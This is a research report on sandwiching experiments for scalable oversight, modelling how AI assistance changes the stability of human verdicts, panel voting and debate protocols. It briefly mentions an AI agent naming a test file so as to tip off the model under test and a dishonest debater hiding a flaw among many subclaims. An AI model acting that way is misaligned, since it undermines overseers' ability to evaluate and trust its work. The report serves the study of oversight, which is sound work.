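# AI assistance and the stability of human verdicts in sandwiching experiments

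## What sandwiching is and how a verdict can vary

A sandwiching experiment tests whether people with help from an AI model can judge work that is otherwise too hard for them. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts it helps and that of the experts who check the result afterwards. Researchers use such experiments to study *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. Most of these experiments test whether the help makes people's verdicts more accurate. A separate question is whether it makes them more stable, meaning that the same person, with the same kind of help, would have reached the same verdict if the question had been worded differently or the options listed in another order.

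### Why people end up judging what they cannot check

Some AI output is easy to check, such as a proof that a computer can verify line by line. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about output that is harder to check. They discuss a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research into making AI safe while people assess the results. They argue that much of this assessment has no clear criteria, such as deciding how much a test on a small, safe model tells us about a larger one, and that people do it badly in systematic ways. They also argue that training makes the problem worse, because developers train models on human approval, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. They expect some mistakes to be of a kind no human colleague would make. For example, an agent might give a test file a name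 that tips off the model under test. Their argument is more a forecast than a measurement, and they grant that reviewers can still catch many of today's errors fairly easily.

The same problem occurs in more ordinary work. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, describe a "verification gap" in software development. A person asks for a website in plain language, a model builds it, and the person can't efficiently check everything it built.

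### Cotra's proposal and the first experiment

Studying how people might oversee a model that outperforms everyone would require such a model, and nobody would be able to mark its answers. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this. Researchers choose a task at which an existing model could already do better than ordinary people but still does worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get good work out of the model, and experts step in only at the end to mark it.

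Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* and described its three roles. The non-experts understand the task and try in good faith to do it, but they lack some of the knowledge or skills it requires. The model has most of that knowledge but can't be relied on to use it well. The experts can do the task properly, but they take no part until it is time to assess how the non-experts did. Until then, the non-experts may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have written.

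Medical advice is the example that Bowman and colleagues borrow from Cotra. A large language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal of outdated research and uninformed chatter. Can a group of people with no medical training get only sound advice out of it, without asking a clinician or opening the medical literature? If clinicians later approve of the advice, that is some evidence that the method would also work in a field where the model has overtaken the clinicians. (Some evidence only, since a model that knows more than everyone may fail in ways that a weaker one does not.)

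In the full version of the design, the non-experts can also retrain the model, and they continue until they are convinced that it does the task well. The experts then compare it with a model they have supervised themselves, and the researchers go back and improve the method. Bowman and colleagues simplified this by keeping the model fixed, so participants could only interact with it through a chat window, and by using multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they didn't need the experts. Keeping the model fixed rules out many methods a real supervisor might want to try. Relying on known answers is arguably the larger limitation, because only questions with one clear answer have them, and those questions are very different from the judgements that concern Bowkis and colleagues. Within these limits, the participants did better with the model than either they or the model did alone.

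In later work, Zhou and colleagues kept the three roles for their website task, but in most runs one AI model played the non-expert and another did the marking. They checked the simulated users against some real ones, but their results are still mainly about the method of questioning users and only indirectly about how people judge.

### Four kinds of help

The person who gives the final verdict is the *judge*, and the AI model that helps is the *assistant*. In chat assistance, which Bowman and colleagues tested, the judge asks the assistant whatever seems useful. Some of their participants cross-examined the assistant by clearing the conversation and asking again in a different way.

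Critique assistance is narrower. The assistant points out possible flaws in a piece of work, and the judge decides whether the flaws are real and how much they matter. For example, the assistant might point out that a medical answer does not account for a drug the patient already takes.

In a *consultancy*, one AI model argues for one answer, and the judge may question the model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, in which the experimenters assign the answer so that the model argues for the correct one only half the time. It also describes *open consultancy*, in which the model chooses which answer to support.

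In debate, two AI models, or two copies of one model, argue for opposing answers, and the judge picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that true arguments would persuade more often than false ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) says that debate may bring out information that a weaker judge would never get from looking at an answer in isolation. Debate also requires one debater to make a wrong answer look as good as possible.

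All four raise the question of *reliance*, the extent to which the judge's verdict follows the assistant's output. Heavy reliance can be sensible. In one of their studies, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that the model answered correctly 75% of the time, so a participant who always copied it would have scored 75%, and few people without the relevant knowledge could expect to do better. In a consultancy with two possible answers and randomly assigned sides, a judge who always followed the assistant could expect to score only 50%.

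*Over-reliance* is following the assistant when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without help. Bowman and colleagues saw something close to this when participants accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the underlying tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Reliance affects the stability of verdicts as well as their accuracy, because the verdicts of a judge who relies heavily on an assistant will be about as consistent as the assistant's answers.

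### Three ways for a verdict to differ

Suppose a person with no medical training has to mark an AI model's answer as sound or unsound, and can consult a chat assistant. The question is "An adult has taken paracetamol for a headache and is still in pain. Can she take ibuprofen as well?" The model correctly answers that most adults can take the two together, and the person marks the answer as sound.

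If she judges the same page again a month later, she may mark it as unsound, though nothing on the page has changed. Perhaps she is tired, asks the assistant a different question, or was unsure the first time. The *noise floor* is the rate at which verdicts differ when the same version is judged again. *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is about unwanted variability in professional judgement. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law paper that cites the book, also cites a well-known finding that the share of favourable parole rulings fell steadily over a session and rose again after the judges' meal breaks. This suggests that the occasion affects rulings, but it does not measure the noise floor, because the judges never ruled on the same case twice.

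Two judges may disagree about whether the same page is sound. *Between-judge disagreement* is the rate at which two judges give different verdicts on the same version of an item. We can learn little from it about how steady either judge is, because two judges can disagree about half of all medical answers even if each would repeat every one of their own verdicts when asked again.

Finally, a verdict can vary when the page changes in a way that should not matter. The question might become "Is it safe for an adult to take ibuprofen on top of paracetamol for a headache?", or the form might list "unsound" before "sound". A *perturbation* is a change like these that leaves the correct verdict the same. The *flip rate* is the share of items on which the verdict differs between the original and the perturbed version. When we ask whether an assistant makes human verdicts more or less stable, we mean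 this kind of variation, which is easy to confuse with the other two. If one group judges the original and another judges the rewording, a difference between two people's verdicts may have nothing to do with the wording. If one person judges both, some of her verdicts would have flipped even if the wording had stayed the same.

With AI judges (AI models that give the verdict themselves), the separation is fairly simple because researchers can repeat a request as often as they like. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that an AI judge called JEV changed none of its decisions over 96 repeated requests, but changed four out of 48 when the researchers paraphrased the marking instructions. *Jagged Judges* (2026) groups identical repeats with two changes that carry no new information, a random string added to the instructions and a swap in the order of two arguments, and treats the resulting variation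 as a floor for harder tests. But swapping the order is a perturbation in the sense above, so any verdict changes it causes should count as flips.

We count flipped verdicts rather than measure how far opinions shift, because the size of a shift doesn't determine whether the verdict changes. A judge whose confidence that the answer is sound drops from 90% to 60% still gives the same verdict, while a drop from 52% to 48% reverses it. *Generative Gap Filling* criticizes an earlier legal study for reporting how widely answers were spread but not how often the final verdict changed. The final verdict is what takes effect in law, and also when a person has to accept or reject a piece of AI work.

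### Stability is not accuracy

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Someone who believes that nobody should ever mix painkillers will mark the ibuprofen answer as unsound in every wording, with a flip rate of zero. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) acknowledge this in *JudgeSense*, a benchmark for AI judges. Their score for agreement across two wordings is perfect for an AI judge that gets every item wrong in the same way both times, and they measure correctness separately. An earlier version of the benchmark confounded the two because it always listed the correct candidate first in its paired comparisons. An AI judge that answered "A" every time, regardless of content, therefore looked both perfectly stable and perfectly accurate.

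Verdicts can also change while accuracy stays about the same. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), the AI model Fable 5.2 tried five separate times to attribute each of 1,240 Reddit comments. Its overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, yet it gave the same answer all five times for only 32.6% of the comments. It was right every time on 25.0% and wrong every time on 63.2%, so on more than half of the comments it was always wrong but did not always give the same answer. This cannot happen when a verdict has only two possible values, because only one of them is wrong. With more options, a study that records only "right" or "wrong" will miss every change from one wrong answer to another.

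A judge should also change a verdict when a relevant detail changes. If the question adds that the adult is thirty weeks pregnant, "yes" becomes bad advice, because doctors advise against ibuprofen that late in pregnancy, and a judge who still marks it as sound has made a mistake. A good test therefore needs some edits that should change the verdict and some that shouldn't. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND Corporation tool for testing AI judges that includes both. Some of its edits alter only the layout, wording or length of a response, and these should leave the score unchanged. Others keep the topic and structure but make the response clearly break the marking rules, and these should reverse the verdict. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) produces four versions of an answer with more and more factual errors while keeping the prose fluent. It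 calls these edits perturbations too, which is somewhat confusing because their whole purpose is to make the answer worse.

### When a paraphrase changes the question

The two sorts of edit are harder to tell apart than they seem. For example, a careless paraphrase can turn the advice "no more than eight tablets in 24 hours" into "eight tablets in 24 hours", which changes a maximum into a dose. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gave the people who checked its paraphrases a list of such errors, including a flipped negation, a changed number, a reversed comparison, a swapped subject and object, and a change of modality (such as "can take" becoming "should take").

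Some errors are subtler. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) discusses a school question that asks which two terms describe the weather. The paraphrase changed one option from "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows", and both people who checked it objected. The content was the same, but the new option was no longer a pair of terms. Errors can also occur in the instructions. In the withdrawn version of *JudgeSense*, one template accidentally reversed the meaning of the answers, as if one wording asked whether a statement was accurate and the other whether it contained an error. A consistent AI judge would answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other, and the benchmark would record a flip. The mistake inflated measured disagreement for every AI judge in the study.

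Rewording a question usually preserves its meaning, but not always. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) had people check about 1,250 pairs of paraphrases, and agreement that the meaning was preserved was above 92% on every dataset. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), which altered questions to distract AI models, had five students check 800 of them. Depending on the dataset, the students judged 87% to 94% equivalent to the original and found that 91% to 99% kept the same answer. These figures are good, but the remainder is about as large as some of the effects researchers want to measure, such as JEV's four changes in 48 (roughly 8%). If 9% of the altered questions in a set have a new answer, even a perfect judge will show a flip rate of 9%.

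This point matters for sandwiching because the judge is by design a person who may not notice that "no more than" has gone missing. The researchers may not notice either, if the subject is outside their field. Known answers to the original questions do not show whether the reworded questions have the same answers. Bowman and colleagues could do without experts, but experts would have a second use here. They could confirm that both versions deserve the same verdict before anyone counts a flip.

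## How an assistant's sensitivity reaches the human verdict

Suppose experts have confirmed that both wordings of the ibuprofen question deserve the same verdict. A judge marks both pages with a chat assistant's help, and her verdicts differ. The rewording may have changed the assistant's answer, which she followed, or it may have changed how she read the page herself. She may also have trusted the assistant on one page and herself on the other, in which case her verdicts can differ even if the wording has no effect on the assistant's answer or her own reading.

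A simple mathematical model, devised for this report rather than taken from the literature, helps to tell these cases apart. Researchers have measured flip rates for people and for AI models working alone, but the examples below use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Following the assistant on both pages or on one

Let fH be the judge's flip rate without help and fA the assistant's flip rate. Let r be the chance that the judge adopts the assistant's verdict. Otherwise, she gives the verdict she would have given alone.

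Start with a judge who decides question by question, so that she adopts the assistant's verdict on both pages or on neither. If she adopts it, her verdict flips exactly when the assistant's does. If not, it flips exactly when her own would have. Her flip rate with help is therefore

r·fA + (1 − r)·fH

This is a weighted average of the two flip rates, so it always lies between them. Help therefore lowers her flip rate if fA is below fH and raises it if fA is above. With fH = 0.20, fA = 0.05 and r = 0.6, her flip rate with help is 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11, just over half her unaided rate.

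Now suppose she decides afresh on each page. If she sees the two pages a month apart, she may well not remember what she did the first time. She adopts the assistant's verdict on both pages with chance r², on neither with chance (1 − r)², and on exactly one with chance 2r(1 − r). When she adopts it on only one page, we have to compare the assistant's verdict on that page with her own verdict on the other. Let d be the rate at which those two verdicts differ. Her flip rate with help is then

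r²·fA + (1 − r)²·fH + 2r(1 − r)·d

With the same numbers and d = 0.35, her flip rate is 0.018 + 0.032 + 0.168, or about 0.22. That is slightly higher than her rate of 0.20 alone, although the assistant flips only a quarter as often as she does alone. Over three quarters of her flips come from questions on which she followed the assistant only once.

A d of 0.35 is plausible. The correct verdict is the same on both pages, so at least one verdict is wrong whenever the two differ, and d can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. An assistant that is wrong 10% of the time and a judge who is wrong 30% of the time could differ on up to 40% of questions. Sandwiching experiments deliberately pair people with a model that knows more than they do, so we should expect a fair amount of disagreement.

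The effect of r is surprising. Keeping the other numbers fixed gives these flip rates:

| Chance of adopting the assistant's verdict (r) | Judge decides by question | Judge decides by page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1/3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 2/3 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A judge who decides page by page whether to follow the assistant is least steady when she follows it about a third of the time. At two thirds, she is only as steady as she would be if she never followed it. The steadiest judge always copies the assistant's answer. This is awkward for oversight because researchers want judges who accept some of the assistant's answers and reject others. Such a judge can still be steady, but only if she rejects the assistant on the same questions each time.

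Most of the extra flips in the by-page case are not caused by the rewording. If the judge saw the identical page twice, she would also sometimes follow the assistant one time and ignore it the other. The assistance has raised her noise floor, and comparing only the original with the rewording would make these flips look like an effect of the wording. Transmission occurs when the perturbation changes the assistant's output and this changes the human verdict. The assistant's verdict changes on 5% of questions, and the judge adopts it on the reworded page 60% of the time, so transmission can explain at most 3 of the 22 flips per hundred questions.

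### When the formulas fail

Both formulas use the same r for the original and the reworded page, but a rewording can change the assistant's tone without changing its verdict. If the assistant sounds confident on the original page and hedges on the reworded one, r might fall from 0.9 to 0.3. In the worked case, this would give a flip rate of about 0.26, which is higher than any fixed r produces. Many of those flips would count as transmission because a change in the assistant's output caused them, even though its verdict hardly ever changes. A low fA therefore doesn't guarantee that transmission is low.

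The formulas also leave out any effect of the assistant on the judge's own thinking. A judge who reads an explanation of how the two painkillers work and then makes up her own mind may be steadier than before if the explanation is good, or less steady if it is confusing. In either case, her unaided fH is the wrong number to put into the formula. With critique assistance or debate, there may be no single verdict for her to adopt, and then r has no clear meaning.

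Another assumption is that the assistant receives the perturbation. This holds if the experimenters paste each page into the assistant's input, but in a chat the judge types her own questions. She might type "ibuprofen with paracetamol ok?" whichever page is in front of her, and the rewording would never reach the assistant. She might also introduce rewordings that no experimenter planned, as the participants who cross-examined the assistant in the Bowman experiment did. A flip rate from a benchmark of tidy paraphrases could therefore be too high or too low for a chat.

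Finally, the formulas treat r as unrelated to which questions make the judge or the assistant flip. This is probably the least realistic assumption, and it is also the easiest to relax.

### Leaning on the assistant for borderline questions

Let r, fA and fH differ from question to question, and go back to the judge who decides by question. On a single question her flip rate is fH + r·(fA − fH). The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a covariance, so over a whole set of questions her flip rate is

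(average r)·(average fA) + (1 − average r)·(average fH) + Cov(r, fA − fH)

The covariance is negative if she relies on the assistant most where it is steadier than she is, and positive if she relies on it most where it is less steady.

For example, suppose half the questions are borderline for the judge and half are clear. Alone, she flips on 38% of the borderline questions and 2% of the clear ones, which averages to the 0.20 used above. The assistant flips on 5% of each. If she adopts its verdict on 90% of the borderline questions and 30% of the clear ones, her flip rate is 0.056. If those two adoption rates are swapped, it is 0.164. If she adopts its verdict on 60% of both, it is 0.11 as before. The averages of r, fA and fH are the same in all three cases, so a study that reported only those averages couldn't show whether assistance made the judge's verdicts much more stable or only slightly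 more stable.

The covariance can also cause an assistant that is steadier on average to raise the judge's flip rate. Suppose the judge flips on 30% of borderline questions and 10% of clear ones, while the assistant flips on 38% and 0%. The assistant's average flip rate is slightly lower than hers (0.19 against 0.20). If she again adopts its verdict on 90% of the borderline questions and 30% of the clear ones, her flip rate rises to 0.22, because she relies on the assistant most on borderline questions, where it flips more often than she does.

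Borderline questions matter because most flips happen there and because an unsure judge has the most reason to ask for help. Whether asking the assistant makes her verdict more stable depends on why the question is borderline. She may be baffled by a question about a common pair of drugs that is routine for the assistant, but both may be undecided when the medical evidence is mixed. We can learn very little about questions with mixed evidence from an fA averaged over a benchmark of mostly easy questions.

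Variation in r across questions also reduces the problem with deciding by page, which arises when a judge follows the assistant on only one page of a pair. A judge who always follows it on some questions and never on others will not do this, so her flip rate is the same as if she decided by question.

### Panels that flip together

The discussion so far has assumed a single judge. Experimenters often take the majority verdict of several people so that one person's mistake won't decide the result. Giving them all the same assistant can defeat this safeguard while making the panel look more reliable.

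Suppose five people mark each medical answer. Without help, each is right 90% of the time on both the original and reworded pages, and their mistakes are independent. All five then get the same assistant, which is right on every original page but wrong on one in ten of the reworded pages. Each person adopts its verdict on 80% of the questions, choosing which questions independently of the others.

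| | Without help | With the shared assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate of one judge | 18% | 11.6% |
| Between-judge disagreement, original page | 18% | 3.9% |
| Between-judge disagreement, reworded page | 18% | 6.5% |
| Flip rate of the majority verdict | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy of one judge, reworded page | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the majority, reworded page | 99.1% | 90.4% |

Each judge has become steadier, and the judges agree with one another far more often. But the majority verdict flips more than five times as often as before, because when the assistant changes its answer, most of the judges change theirs too. On the reworded pages, the voting gain (the rise in accuracy from pooling verdicts instead of taking them singly) drops from nine percentage points to less than half a point. Testing only the original pages would reveal none of this, because the assistant is always right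 on those pages and raises each judge's accuracy from 90% to 98%.

For a panel, then, we should compare the assistant's flip rate with the unaided majority's, not a typical member's. An assistant that flips on 5% of questions is steadier than any of these five people but much less steady than their majority vote.

A real panel without help would flip more often than the 1.7% in the example, because people don't make their mistakes independently. A misleading phrase tends to mislead everyone in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues list shared biases among human reviewers as a source of correlated error, along with the shared weights and training data of AI agents. They write about evidence on AI safety rather than panels, but the statistical problem is the same. In their example, ten research papers suggest that a new model is safe. Ten independent papers would be strong evidence, but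 if they all rest on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they provide little more evidence than one.

Judges' findings can depend on one another as a group even when no two of them are correlated, so measuring how often pairs of judges disagree can miss the problem. A more direct test is to give the whole panel both versions of a question and see whether the majority verdict changes. Giving each judge a different assistant might also help, although models trained on similar data may well change their answers on the same questions.

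### Splitting a task into steps

Many oversight proposals split a hard question into smaller ones that a person can judge. The smaller questions should be easier, but each one adds a chance of error. Suppose an argument has ten steps and a judge has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. She has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of getting all ten right, and so about a 40% chance of making at least one error. Likewise, if a rewording has an independent 5% chance of flipping her verdict on each step, it will flip at least one verdict in about 40% of such arguments.

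In a chain of ten steps, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 5% if the errors always occur together and 50% if they never coincide. A chain fails if any step fails, so ten errors in one argument are no worse than one. An assistant that causes errors to cluster therefore does less harm in a chain than in a majority vote.

There is little evidence on how people handle such steps. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

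Zhang and colleagues study the problem mathematically using interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted "prover" tries to convince a weaker "verifier" that a claim is true. In the classical theory the verifier is an algorithm that never makes mistakes, but here it is a person who carries out each check correctly with probability at least c.

The running example is a conference schedule. An AI model claims that the schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer checks requirements drawn at random from a complete list. If one of the J requirements fails, a random check has at least a 1/J chance of finding it, or at least c/J allowing for the organizer's mistakes. Each passed check makes a hidden conflict less likely. She accepts the schedule after enough passes and rejects it if any check fails. For her to accept a correct schedule, she must carry out every check correctly and the model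 must answer every question adequately, so the guarantee for a correct schedule is a product of probabilities.

With a long list, the two kinds of error pull hard against each other. Take 20 requirements and c = 0.98, and suppose the organizer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a schedule that has a conflict. Their bounds then require 60 passed checks. Even if the model answers every question adequately, the guaranteed chance that a correct schedule survives all 60 is 0.98 to the sixtieth power, or about 30%. (The true chance could be higher, since a botched check may still happen to pass.)

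Splitting can nevertheless be better than judging everything at once. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two matrices. One is to multiply the matrices in full, which a person does correctly with probability 0.938. This leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product, above their target of 5%. The other is to run five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time. Together, the tests lower this maximum to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. But these figures depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is for a person. When they halve the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, it also meets their targets for both wrong and correct products. Their simulations used AI models in both roles, so the results don't measure how reliably people carry out checks.

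High accuracy on both wordings of a claim guarantees a low flip rate, although none of the above measures stability. When two verdicts on the same true claim differ, one of them is a rejection. So if a procedure rejects a true claim at most 10% of the time in each wording, its verdicts on the two wordings can differ at most 20% of the time.

### What formal work assumes about human error

Most mathematical work on debate gives people a much smaller role. It treats them as an "oracle", a black box that answers the few questions an efficient procedure sends to it, and their answers define what is correct. This leaves little room for a person to be mistaken, and the theorems differ mainly in how much they let the answers vary.

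*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows human answers to be random. Each question has some probability of a "yes", and each answer is an independent draw. One AI debater works through a long task step by step, a second may object to any step, and people judge only the disputed step. In the paper's example, the task is to review studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first debater excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the second debater objects, human raters judge the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

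Independent noise does little harm, because the procedure can ask more raters. Small shifts in the same direction are more dangerous. In a task with T steps, a change of about 1/T in the probability of "yes" at each step can add up to a large change in the final answer. The paper therefore assumes that the task is "K-Lipschitz", meaning that the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times the largest change in any single question's probability. If the change comes from a rewording, K limits how much the raters' sensitivity to wording can affect the final verdict. With K = 5, a rewording that moves each rater's probability by no more than two percentage points moves the final probability by less than ten.

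The number of human judgements needed for that protection grows with the square of K, so the procedure saves effort only when K is well below the square root of T, the number of steps in the task. Every task satisfies the condition for some K of about the size of T, but the limit is then useless. The paper leaves open what happens when people answer some of the questions wrongly.

In a later protocol, a prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks a subclaim to split further, and this continues until a person judges the last one directly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed it to deal with a debater who hides a flaw among so many subclaims that nobody can find it. They require a true argument to be "ρ-stable". If no subclaim has more than a chance ε of coming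 out wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρ·ε of changing. (An earlier preprint defined this condition differently, which led to an error in the main theorem, and three of the authors found and corrected it.)

Their example is a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies favour it, overturning a quarter of those would erase the majority, so ρ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10. If each part has a 5% chance of error, the drug claim has at most a 20% chance of changing, however many studies there are, and the chain has at most a 50% chance. These limits hold even when the errors are correlated, which is why the chain's limit is above the 40% chance it would have with independent errors.

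An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, but the protection against a dishonest prover does not depend on stability. The protocol therefore rejects some true arguments because they are unstable. This seems reasonable when the subclaims rest on rough human judgement. Requiring stability helps less at the last step, where the protocol treats the person's answer as correct. The paper lists systematic human error as a problem for future work.

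Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use only one prover but make a similar assumption, that the final output stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. A prover would then have to falsify many answers to alter the result, so a verifier can spot-check some of them. If the result depended on every answer being right, the verifier would have to check them all. They need some such assumption because other researchers have proved that no efficient single-prover method works for every task.

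They argue that the assumption is natural, since people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would mean little. Where a task isn't robust enough, they suggest rephrasing the question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. These remedies only work if the errors in the repeated answers are independent. Five people who consult the same assistant may in effect give one answer five times, as in the panel above. Rephrasing has a better chance against an assistant that is sensitive to wording, because the different phrasings may reveal that its answer changes, but it doesn't help with a mistake the assistant makes under every phrasing.

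Human errors that extra raters will not average out are harder to handle. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which. In the proposed debate, one debater defends a claim and the other may overrule the human answer on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender wins only with an argument that would survive that many errors.

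But the fraction depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, while debaters trained to win learn to ask mostly questions from that 1%. The same problem affects every quantity in the adoption model. If a researcher measures fH on a sample of ordinary medical questions, the result can be much too low for the questions an assistant steers the judge towards.

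A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure ε for questions with no known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers to compare against. Otherwise, developers could set ε just below the level at which the method stops being useful, though that choice would be based on the method's usefulness rather than on how often people are wrong.

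## How often people and AI models change their verdicts when working alone

An assistant can make a person's verdicts more stable, but this depends largely on which of them changes verdicts less often when working alone. The adoption model in the last section used invented rates for both. Researchers have studied these changes far more thoroughly in AI models than in people. Studies of people usually repeat an item unchanged, which gives the noise floor, while studies of AI models often also change the wording, order or framing.

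### People who judge the same item twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the human retest closest to judging AI output. Participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The model was given personal details about the participant for only one answer in each pair. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The other 32% may include pairs they now called about equal, so the rate of reversals could be lower.

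The sample was only 75 comparisons from ten people, so the true rate of change could easily be anywhere from 20% to 45%. People kept their strong preferences more often than their slight ones (74% versus 59%), but the sample is too small to establish that this difference is real.

A person can change 32% of her verdicts and still have real preferences. Suppose she judges each pair twice, never calls a tie, and picks her favourite answer 80% of the time, regardless of what she chose before. Her two choices will then differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

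By the same reasoning, if she picks an answer with probability p in the original wording and q in the new one, her verdict flips with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This exceeds the average noise floor of the two wordings by (p − q)². The flip rate under rewording should therefore fall below that average only by chance, so retests of unchanged items give a rough lower limit for that rate.

People seem to be steadier when a task depends less on personal taste. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person and OpenAI's GPT-4o each sorted the same news texts by topic twice, under the same instructions. Their consistency, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was about 0.80 for the person and 0.93 for the model. For labels with no natural order, the share that changed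 can't exceed one minus alpha, so the person changed at most about 20% of the labels and the model at most about 7%. Comparisons on the same items are rare, but this one involves only one person and a model from 2024.

Ratings on a scale are harder to turn into flip rates. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, depending on the kind of similarity. An average of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the ratings moved by one point or that a few moved much further. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated AI-generated images twice, six months apart, and the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately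 (a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the changes were to a neighbouring score. A change like this reverses a verdict only if it crosses the cutoff, as a change from two to three does when three or more means "acceptable".

One part of a judgement can also be steadier than another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared how an expert read three Sumerian myths on two occasions, months apart. The expert divided each myth in much the same places both times but labelled the sections differently. A person checking an AI's work might likewise notice the same odd passage twice but change her mind about whether it is a mistake.

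The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same survey question, asked months apart, were close to random on some issues. Drawing on his work, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suspect in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people who rate AI output for training also sometimes answer without having a view. They think this is most likely when the question is about values or is unfamiliar, and least likely when one answer is clearly better. The judge in a sandwiching experiment falls between these cases, since her question has a correct answer but she lacks the knowledge to recognize it.

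### Order and framing effects in people

The best-known measurement of framing comes from a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200 people, and the other was a gamble with the same expected result. When the description gave the number of lives saved, 72% preferred the certain programme. When it gave the number of deaths, which was 400 under the certain programme, only 22% preferred that programme.

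Different people answered the two versions, so the experiment can only put limits on how many people would switch. If one group had answered both versions in these proportions, at least 50% of its members would have switched, because 72% and 22% are 50 points apart. Up to 94% could have switched, if 72% went one way and 22% went the other. Tversky and Kahneman designed the problem to demonstrate the effect, and it has no correct answer, so we shouldn't expect rewording the ibuprofen question to flip half of all verdicts.

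Evidence on order is weaker. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) finds that people choosing between two AI answers did not tend to favour either position (p = 0.593). Order could still have affected individual verdicts. If half the people always picked the first answer and half always picked the second, neither position would win more often, yet swapping the order would reverse every verdict. People who moved back and forth between the two answers at least twice also disagreed with one another more often. The researchers read this as a sign of indecision, and a trivial change is most likely to alter the verdicts of undecided people.

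Inconsistent people can also affect what a group decides. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority classification changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing other raters instead would also change some majorities, so inconsistency explains at most part of that figure.

### What trivial changes do to AI judges

*Jagged Judges*, a study Meta researchers released in August 2026, has the most detailed figures for AI judges. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI judged items from six datasets, deciding whether AI responses were harmful, whether statements were toxic, whether a person or an AI had written a text, and whether answers to political questions hedged or refused. The researchers asked for each judgment both as a two-way verdict and on a five-point scale, which made 14 tasks in all. On the five-point scale, a verdict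 generally counted as changed only if it moved at least two points.

The study used 100 items from most datasets. Wherever they could tell in advance which items were likely to be borderline, the researchers chose those, because easy items would hardly ever produce a change. They took each model's first valid verdict as the baseline and turned off deliberate randomness where the model allowed it. Then they ran three tests that gave the model no new information:

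- They repeated the identical request ten times. This changed between 1.1% and 11.7% of verdicts, depending on the model.
- They repeated it ten times with a different random string in the instructions each time, and told the model to ignore the string. This changed between 2.4% and 11.8%.
- They presented two opposing arguments in both orders. This changed between 1.9% and 6.4%.

Each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts on average across the three tests. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the smallest share and Grok-4.1 Reasoning the largest.

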